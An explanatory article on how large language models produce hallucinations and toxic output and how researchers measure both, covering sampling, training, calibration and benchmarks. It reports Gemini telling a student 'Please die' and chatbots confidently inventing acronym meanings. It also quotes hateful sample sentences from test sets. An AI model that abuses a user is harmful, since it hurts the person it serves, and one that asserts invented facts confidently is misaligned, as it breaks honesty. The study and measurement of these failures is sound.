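# Hallucination and Toxic Output in Large Language Models: How They Arise and How They Are Provoked

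## How does a language model produce an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. Their answers are often useful, but two kinds of failure, hallucination and toxic output, have drawn particular attention. A hallucination is a plausible, specific statement that is false or that the supplied material does not support. Toxic output is text that is openly or implicitly abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning.

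*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of hallucination. On 11 November 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match, and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said "I don't know" or asked for more context. The letters fit a real organisation, the Production Guild of Great Britain, which appears in a diagram in the paper.

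The toxic case is a year older. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults. The Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) dates the exchange to 13 November 2024. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini called Reddy "a stain on the universe" and ended its message with "Please die. Please." Google described the reply as "non-sensical" and said that it broke company policy and that the company had acted to prevent similar ones. Some forum users suspected that someone had manipulated the chatbot. Reddy denied provoking it, and Google did not answer CBS News' specific questions about whether such manipulation is possible.

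### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Models process text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters. For example, a model may split DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K. A token averages roughly four characters. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a study of 26 models on an agent benchmark, measured 3.9 to 4.2 characters of visible text per token in several OpenAI and xAI models.

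Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a stop marker comes up. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

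Nothing in this loop checks a statement against the world, unless the developer has connected a search engine or some other tool.

Sampling means picking a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

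In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The table below uses invented numbers to show a distribution that would produce such behaviour. For simplicity, it treats each reply as a single token.

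| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 30% | 85% | 100% |
| 1 January | 10% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 15 June | 6% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 3 July | 4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| The other 362 dates together | 50% | 0.7% | 0% |

At temperature 1, seven replies in ten name a date. If the true birthday is among the 362 other dates, which have a probability of about 0.14% each, a thousand replies would include about 300 that say "I don't know", one or two correct dates and nearly 700 false ones. Lowering the temperature helps here, but only because "I don't know" is the most likely single reply. If 25 percentage points moved from "I don't know" to the dates, in proportion to their existing probabilities, "I don't know" would fall to 5% and "1 January" would rise to about 14%. At temperature 0, the model would then give the same false answer, "1 January", every time.

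In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply twice. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced this mainly to server load in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. This especially affects models that write out long reasoning, in which *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small differences in early tokens can grow into different lines of reasoning.

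A screenshot of a bad reply is thus one sample from the distribution of possible replies. It shows that the model can give that reply, but estimating how often such replies occur requires many runs.

### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer fits the model to a very large body of text. At each position the model gives some probability to the token that actually follows, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise that probability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process in unusual detail for two open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used a further 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a final stage extended the length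 of text that the models can handle.

The training text isn't labeled as true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the model sees only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. The result is a base model, which continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It draws on three main methods:

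- **Worked examples.** The model trains on prompts paired with good replies, and learns to predict those replies token by token. The usual name is supervised fine-tuning.
- **Preferences.** People, or another model, judge which of two replies to the same prompt is better. Training then makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model generates replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score may come from a direct check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, or from a reward model, a second network that estimates how good a reply is.

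Developers combine these methods differently. Olmo 3 was trained on worked examples, then on preferences, then with reinforcement learning. Another open model, Apertus 1.5, went through reinforcement learning before preferences, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using worked examples and reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding. One model is then trained to match the experts' probabilities, a step known as distillation. A finding that "post-training" causes some behaviour may therefore not hold for a model trained with a different recipe.

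### Chat models, reasoning models and the prompt

Post-training can turn the same base model into a chat model, which replies directly, or a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before answering. Ettinger and colleagues made both from the Olmo 3 base model: "Instruct", which gives short, direct replies, and "Think", which reasons step by step. Some models can do both. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes a setting in Qwen3, a family of open models, that switches reasoning on or off. When it is off, the software inserts an empty reasoning block, and the model goes straight to its reply.

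Counting letters shows why the written steps can help. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and gave the correct answer, one. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the spelled-out letters were in DeepSeek-R1's input when it produced the count.

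The benefit of longer reasoning depends on the task. Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 80.6 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while the older OLMo 2 Instruct of the same size scored 4.6. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, Olmo 3.1 Think scored 30.9 and the older model 37.2. The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it provides no evidence that longer reasoning supplies missing facts.

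Users of commercial models often cannot read the chain of thought. In the tests reported in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Grok 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6 returned it encrypted, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 returned no reasoning text.

A chatbot's input contains more than what the user types. The operator, meaning the company or developer that runs the service, can place instructions called the system prompt before the user's message. The system prompt may set a tone, a role or a list of forbidden subjects. A chat template joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message into one sequence of tokens, with special markers between the parts. The whole sequence affects the probability of the next token.

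### Calibration

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives to answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

For free-text answers, researchers first have to work out the model's probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

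Later training often worsened calibration, and many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of small open models built on Mistral-7B, the version trained only on worked examples was better calibrated than the version that also had preference training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but also raised expected calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Using the chat template added another 2.74%.

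Chain of thought can also disturb calibration, sometimes by making a model underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer among 50 replies was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of those replies than its accuracy warranted.

A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday, but 364 out of 365 of its sampled answers will be false. The formal argument that pretraining itself leads to errors builds on this point.

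### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network made of a stack of layers. For each token in the text, the network holds a long list of numbers. This internal state is called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayers transform the information at each position separately; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, also links them to the retrieval of facts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simplified formula for one layer, in which attention turns the incoming state H into U = H + attention(H), and the outgoing state is U + MLP(U). After the last layer, the network converts the state at the final position into probabilities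 for the next token. Because the layers run in a fixed order, an attention head cannot use a result that only a later layer computes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out this limit, which matters for questions that require combining several facts.

### Where a false or abusive answer can enter

Faults first enter a language model through its training data. Large collections of text contain insults, threats and factual errors, and models repeat some of the errors. The pretraining objective adds another risk because it favours likely text, and an invented expansion of an acronym can look as likely as the real one. Post-training removes many of these faults, but it can also strengthen them, for example when the scoring gives credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

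The prompt shifts the probabilities before the model begins its reply. A question with a false premise (an untrue assumption) makes some false answers more likely, and hostile text earlier in a conversation can make abuse more likely. If the model writes out its reasoning, a wrong step becomes part of the text it uses to compute everything that follows.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the PGGB answers to the pretraining objective and to scoring that rewards guesses. No comparable explanation exists for the Gemini message, since Google did not name a cause in its statement to CBS News.

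## What counts as a hallucination, and how is it measured?

The three invented meanings of PGGB are hallucinations under almost any definition. Researchers disagree about less obvious cases, such as a true detail that a summary adds to its source, or a guess that the model presents as a guess. The definition determines which replies count as hallucinations in a published rate.

### Definitions

The simplest definition of a hallucination is a statement that doesn't match the facts. Kalai and colleagues described hallucinations as "plausible yet incorrect statements" in their 2025 preprint and as "confident, plausible falsehoods" in the version published in Nature in 2026. They avoid borderline cases in their mathematical argument by dividing the plausible replies to a prompt into valid replies and errors, without specifying how to classify each reply. Valid replies include abstentions such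 as "I don't know".

An older approach, from research on automatic summaries, compares the output with a source document. Maynez and colleagues (2020) separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues applied the same division to other kinds of text generation. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the reference text. Another answer names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. That addition is an extrinsic hallucination, even if it is true, because the reference text does not mention the date.

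This strictness suits a summary of a medical record, because the reader needs to know that every detail came from the record. It makes less sense for an open question with no document attached.

Some researchers also use the training data as a source. Bang and colleagues (2025) look for contradictions with the model's input or training data, a method that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) contrast with their own in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis. By Bang and colleagues' standard, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training text is wrong but not hallucinating. Few outsiders can apply this standard to a commercial model, since developers rarely publish the training data.

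Huang and colleagues' 2023 survey distinguishes two main types of hallucination. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or have no basis in them, while faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the model's own earlier statements. Alansari and Luqman illustrate factuality with a model that gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and faithfulness with one that is asked for an Arabic translation and replies with an English sentence about plastic.

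*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits these two classes into 11 categories and uses them to train programs that detect hallucinations. The first three rows of the table below belong to faithfulness and the last two to factuality.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Conflict with the instruction | Wrong type of task; unmet requirement, such as length, format or tone |
| Conflict with the supplied text | Contradiction; unsupported addition; omission of a needed detail |
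| Conflict within the output | Self-contradiction or flawed reasoning; repetitive or disjointed text |
| Contradiction of known facts | Error of recall; error of inference, such as confusing two people or the order of events |
| Fabrication | Invented person, object or concept; invented claim or quotation about a real one |

Many of the categories in this table have little to do with falsehood. For example, a summary counts as a hallucination if it exceeds its word limit or repeats itself. The taxonomy's test set, HADTest, contains 1,124 hallucinated texts, but only 261 (23%) fall into the four factuality categories. The largest category is repetitive or disjointed text, with 197. A program could therefore score well on HADTest even if it is poor at spotting false claims.

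Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a broader taxonomy that also includes flattery, oversimplification, a false impression that everyone agrees, and worse answers to badly written prompts. As legal scholars, they are concerned that regulators who look only at accuracy will miss answers that mislead without containing a false sentence. That is a fair point about regulation, but such a broad category is hard to measure, because checking answers against a key can reveal a wrong date but not an explanation that is too simple.

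### Borderline cases

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, guesses "3 July" and happens to be right. Kalai and colleagues' definition does not count the answer as a hallucination because it is true, and a factual test marks it correct. A definition based on support does count it as a hallucination, because neither a document nor the training data supports it. The support-based definition is more useful for predicting the model's next guess, which will probably be wrong.

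A hedged guess is harder to classify. If it is false, it fits Kalai and colleagues' 2025 wording but arguably not their 2026 wording, because it is not confident. Jackson and colleagues give their grading program an example in which a model is asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet, but the correct grade is "not attempted", which earns neither credit nor a penalty. A reply of "probably Goldman" would presumably count as wrong, because the instructions reserve "not attempted" for replies that refuse, leave out the answer, admit ignorance or ask for more context or tools. Kalai and colleagues concede that a choice between correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple, and that tests should also handle phrases such as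 "I would guess".

Arithmetic errors fit some definitions better than others. Alansari and Luqman classify the answer "50" to 5 + 5 × 5, which equals 30, as a logical inconsistency, a type of faithfulness hallucination. Xu and colleagues likewise group flawed reasoning with self-contradiction. Kalai and colleagues also treat miscounting the letters in a word as a hallucination. They give it a different cause from an invented birthday, because the model represents text as tokens, which makes letters hard to count. The intrinsic–extrinsic division has no obvious place for a sum that involves no source document.

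Most accounts do not count fiction that the user asked for as hallucination. Xu and colleagues exclude artistic and creative fiction from fabrication. In the formal scheme of Kalai and colleagues, validity depends on the prompt, so a story about a talking dragon can be a valid reply to a request for fiction. Alansari and Luqman still find the boundary unclear, because invented material can be valuable to someone looking for ideas.

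Finally, a model might make a false statement while its internal state contains evidence that the statement is false. The definitions above all judge only the text, so any that cover false statements also cover this case. Some people would prefer to call it a lie. Checking the statement against an answer key can't settle whether it is one, because the difference lies in what happened inside the model.

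### The dispute over the word

In psychology, a hallucination is a false perception. A language model that answers a typed question perceives nothing, so critics have proposed other words.

"Confabulation" is the psychological term for filling gaps in memory with invented details, without intending to deceive. It fits an invented birthday well. Some researchers also use the word in a narrower technical sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines a confabulation as an answer that a model gives without enough knowledge to support it, so that the answer is arbitrary or changes when someone repeats the question. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai are an example. Researchers can look for confabulations of this kind without an answer key by asking the same question many times, but this method misses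 errors that the model repeats every time.

The harsher proposed term is "bullshit", which Li and colleagues trace to a 2024 paper by Hicks and colleagues. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Hicks and colleagues argue that this describes all of a language model's output, because the same process produces its true and false sentences. "Hallucination" suggests instead that a system that normally perceives the world correctly has briefly malfunctioned.

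Calling all of a model's output bullshit does not distinguish a wrong birthday from a right one, so the word cannot replace "hallucination" in a measurement. The claim that models are indifferent to truth also fits some models better than others. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the confidence of most base models tracks how often they are right, and some chat models decline most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong. A defender can reply that training on text and rewards produces this behaviour without any concern for truth. Another objection is that a bullshitter normally tries to make an impression, which requires intentions. Hicks and colleagues answer this with a category of "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead.

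"Hallucination" remains the usual term in research and in product tests.

### How researchers measure it

The most common test consists of short factual questions with one right answer. SimpleQA has 4,326 such questions and grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write them from authoritative sources, then tried them on many leading models to make sure the questions were hard enough. The models answer without search or other tools, under instructions to make clear when they do not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

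AA-Omniscience also has a grade for partly correct answers. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The grading can be harsh. Under the grading instructions, "1.5" is incorrect if the software version is "1.5.0", and this error raises the hallucination rate as much as naming the wrong county in a court case.

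A second method checks the output against a document that the model received. A person or program compares a summary with its source and looks for contradictions and unsupported additions. The checker needs no outside knowledge, so the method is convenient for company records and other private material. However, it cannot catch a false statement that the model copied from the source.

Long answers mix true and false claims, so researchers often check them claim by claim. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into small factual statements and calculates the share that a reference such as Wikipedia supports. This share can differ greatly from a score for whole answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, 5% of claims are false on average, but the chance that a 20-claim answer contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Kalai and colleagues' formal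 definition counts such an answer as an error, however many of its other claims are true. However, a model can raise its percentage of supported claims by making only a few safe ones.

Calibration error is not a substitute for any of these methods, since a perfectly calibrated model can still get almost every unknown birthday wrong.

### Errors in the graders

Most large tests use another language model as the grader. Grading is easier when the model has a reference answer to compare with. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did, but they give no error rate for it. They also scored a sample of models ten times and found almost no variation in the overall result. This rules out much random noise, but not consistent mistakes by the grader.

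Detecting hallucinations without an answer key is much harder. Half of the texts in HADTest contain a hallucination, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 63% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 59%. Their own HAD-14B, a small open model with 14 billion parameters, reached 89%, but GPT-4o had created the errors in both its training data and the test by deliberately inserting them into correct texts.

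HAD-14B did far worse on FaithBench, a collection of summaries with naturally occurring errors. Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on hallucinated and clean texts. HAD-14B scored 52%, where chance is 50%, and all the detectors compared scored between 45% and 58%. FaithBench is a hard test because it concentrates on summaries that earlier detectors disagreed about, and newer graders may do better. Still, these results are a reason to distrust a hallucination rate that depends on an unchecked detector.

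HAD-14B detected errors of inference better when Xu and colleagues gave it relevant passages from Wikipedia. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 27 to 52 out of 100.

Even a fairly good grader can overstate a low hallucination rate. Suppose that 5 in 100 claims are false, and that a grader correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 false claims and 9.5 true ones, and report a hallucination rate of 14%.

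### Why the denominator matters

Three numbers from AA-Omniscience circulate widely. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define them as:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The denominator excludes correct answers.

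In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 would fail to answer 61 correctly, and would give wrong answers to about 49 of those (81% of 61). Claude 4.5 Haiku would fail on 84 and give wrong answers to about 22 of those (26% of 84). Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives an index of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

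| Measure | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 39% | 16% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | about 49% | about 22% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 81% | 26% |
| Wrong, out of correct and wrong answers together | about 56% | about 58% |
| Omniscience Index | about −10 | about −6 |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as the other model, and also more than twice as many false ones. The fourth row matters to someone deciding whether to believe a definite answer. The two models are nearly equal on that measure, and the small gap could be due to rounding.

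The index also depends on the choice of penalty for wrong answers. It subtracts a full point for each one, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might subtract only half a point. With that change, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, which reverses their order. The two models would tie at a penalty of about 0.83 points. A model that declined every question would score 0 under either rule, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

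A similar reversal occurs on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate but made almost four times as many errors. A model's hallucination rate also depends on its instructions. When Kalai and colleagues told the models that wrong answers would carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, and its errors rose to 76.7%.

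Reports sometimes give the wrong denominator for a hallucination rate. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would add up to 142% of the answers. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions.

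### Current scores

Artificial Analysis now uses version 1.1 of the test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, this version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers each question once. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the old version.

On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models ran at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and its Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

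Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the same page, 79% at maximum effort, and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Since the model did not answer 21 of every 100 questions correctly, its hallucination rate must be about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. That is more than twice the rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku in 2025, yet Claude Fable 5.2 gave roughly half as many wrong answers per 100 questions, on a harder set. The two Gemini models gave fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, but they also got fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.2.

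A model that knows little can also have a very low hallucination rate. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a small open model, had the lowest rate, 1%. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, so it does not measure how many questions the model got right.

A model can become more accurate and also give more false answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) and also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about two more correct answers and two more wrong ones, so the index stayed level.

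Comparing scores from different dates requires particular care, because test versions and effort settings differ. Even the same model can have different scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Claude Fable 5, more than eight points below its September figure.

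## What counts as toxic output, and how is it measured?

Toxicity depends partly on how people take a text, so researchers can't check for it against an answer key, as they can in a factual test. They instead need a written definition, and people or programs to apply it.

### Rudeness or harm

Most studies took their definition from the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. A website sends it a text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

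This definition depends on how readers react, and toxic posts do not always make them leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there. They also found that the people who labelled Jigsaw's training data followed a looser rule, counting a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to affect the discussion.

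Researchers who use Perspective cannot change its definition of toxicity. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) points out that language-model benchmarks adopted Perspective unchanged, even though generated text can differ in length, topic and style from the comments it was trained on. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark known as HELM, used Perspective and acknowledged that it had no more precise definition of toxicity.

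Other definitions start from hatred, threats and the demeaning of groups. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make models less toxic, gave its raters a list that included hate speech, slurs, dehumanising language, threats, harassment and the glorification of violence. The list also covered language that demeans people for their identity, such as their race, gender or religion. One example marked as toxic is "Women should obey their husbands because it is their natural role." A rater looking for rudeness might pass that sentence because it is politely worded. "What a stupid question" is rude and could drive someone out of a discussion, but it doesn't threaten anyone or demean a group.

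Wang and colleagues' list is close to the definition of toxic output as abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning text, which excludes mere rudeness. The message Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy is toxic under either approach, though it is not hate speech in the usual sense because it did not attack him for a characteristic such as race or religion.

Toxicity also differs from social bias, which may show only across many outputs. A model that writes warmer reference letters for men than for equally qualified women is biased, even if no single letter insults anyone. Dangerous instructions, such as a polite guide to making a poison, are harmful, but their language need not be toxic. A safety score that combines toxicity with dangerous instructions therefore cannot show how often a model is abusive.

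A text can contain an offensive word without being toxic. A history lesson may quote a slur, and a reply condemning an insult may repeat it. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) give pairs of sentences from HateCheck, a test of hate-speech detectors, that use the same word for different purposes. For example, "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful, while "We fought hard for queer rights" is not.

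### Implicit toxicity

Some text demeans people without using any offensive word. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how implicit hate speech works through stereotypes, sarcasm, jokes and metaphors. In one example, the writer claims that people's worth correlates with the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence contains no slur and names no race, and its vocabulary is almost scientific.

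That example comes from ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Its hateful statements are politely worded and avoid slurs and profanity, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026).

Raters have to judge the claim in a sentence to recognise implicit toxicity. In Wang and colleagues' guide, "Immigrants contribute to the economy and cultural diversity" is non-toxic, while a statement that illegal immigrants have come to steal jobs and commit crimes is toxic. Neither contains a swear word or a slur. Raters who disagree about immigration may also disagree about where blunt political opinion ends and abuse begins.

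### The RealToxicityPrompts dataset

The best-known test of toxic output is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so they selected 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, or 100,000 in all. They split each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt for a model to continue. Perspective rated 21,744 of these prompts as toxic, with a score of at least 0.5, and 77,272 as non-toxic.

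Gehman and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. They summarised the 25 Perspective scores, s₁ to s₂₅, in two ways:

Expected maximum toxicity = the average, over all prompts, of the highest score among s₁ … s₂₅

Toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which at least one of s₁ … s₂₅ is 0.5 or more

GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50% on the non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 87% on the toxic prompts. GPT-3 was then a base model, without the post-training that developers now use to discourage abuse, so these results are only of historical interest.

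Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations reaches a toxicity score of 0.5, so it can be much higher than the share of continuations that are toxic. If each continuation has a 2% chance of reaching 0.5, the chance that all 25 stay below it is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so the toxicity probability is about 40%. If the chance per continuation is one in a thousand, the toxicity probability is about 2.5%. Any comparison has to use the same number of continuations, because with 5 instead of 25, the model with the 2% chance would have a toxicity probability of only about 10%.

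Real prompts vary in how likely they are to produce toxic text. Surana and colleagues sampled one continuation per prompt from GPT-2 Small, a small open model from 2019. About 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts reached a toxicity score of 0.5. If every prompt carried that risk, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations would be about 66%, but Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for the same model. Surana and colleagues used only some of the prompts and a later version of Perspective, but uneven risk could also explain the difference. For example, if half the prompts had a risk of 8.4% and the other half had none, the average would still be 4.2%, but the toxicity probability would be 44%.

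Both measures suit a developer who wants to know whether a model ever produces abuse. The share of continuations that are toxic, called the toxic fraction, is more informative about a typical user's experience. HELM used it as its main measure.

### What a score of 0.8 means

A Perspective score expresses how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A mild insult that every reader recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled death threat. For this reason, *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, used language models to rate severity instead. Expected maximum toxicity is likewise a poor guide to how bad a model's worst outputs are.

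Reading the score as a probability needs care because the probability depends on how common toxic texts are. Gehman and colleagues considered this reading justified because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did so on a set of texts of which half were toxic. In such a set, there are four toxic texts for every harmless one among those that score 0.8. If only 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, there are 19 harmless outputs for each toxic one, and the same score would correspond to odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%, assuming that toxic and harmless texts each receive the same spread of scores in both settings.

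### How toxicity classifiers err

Perspective is a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how toxic a text is. Such programs learn from examples that people have labelled, so a word that often occurs in abuse can raise the score of a harmless sentence.

It is well documented that naming a minority group can raise a text's toxicity score. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud. In one experiment, they changed only the group named in a sentence, replacing a majority group with a minority one. Using the word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. In another test, Google Cloud's service received 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people and flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

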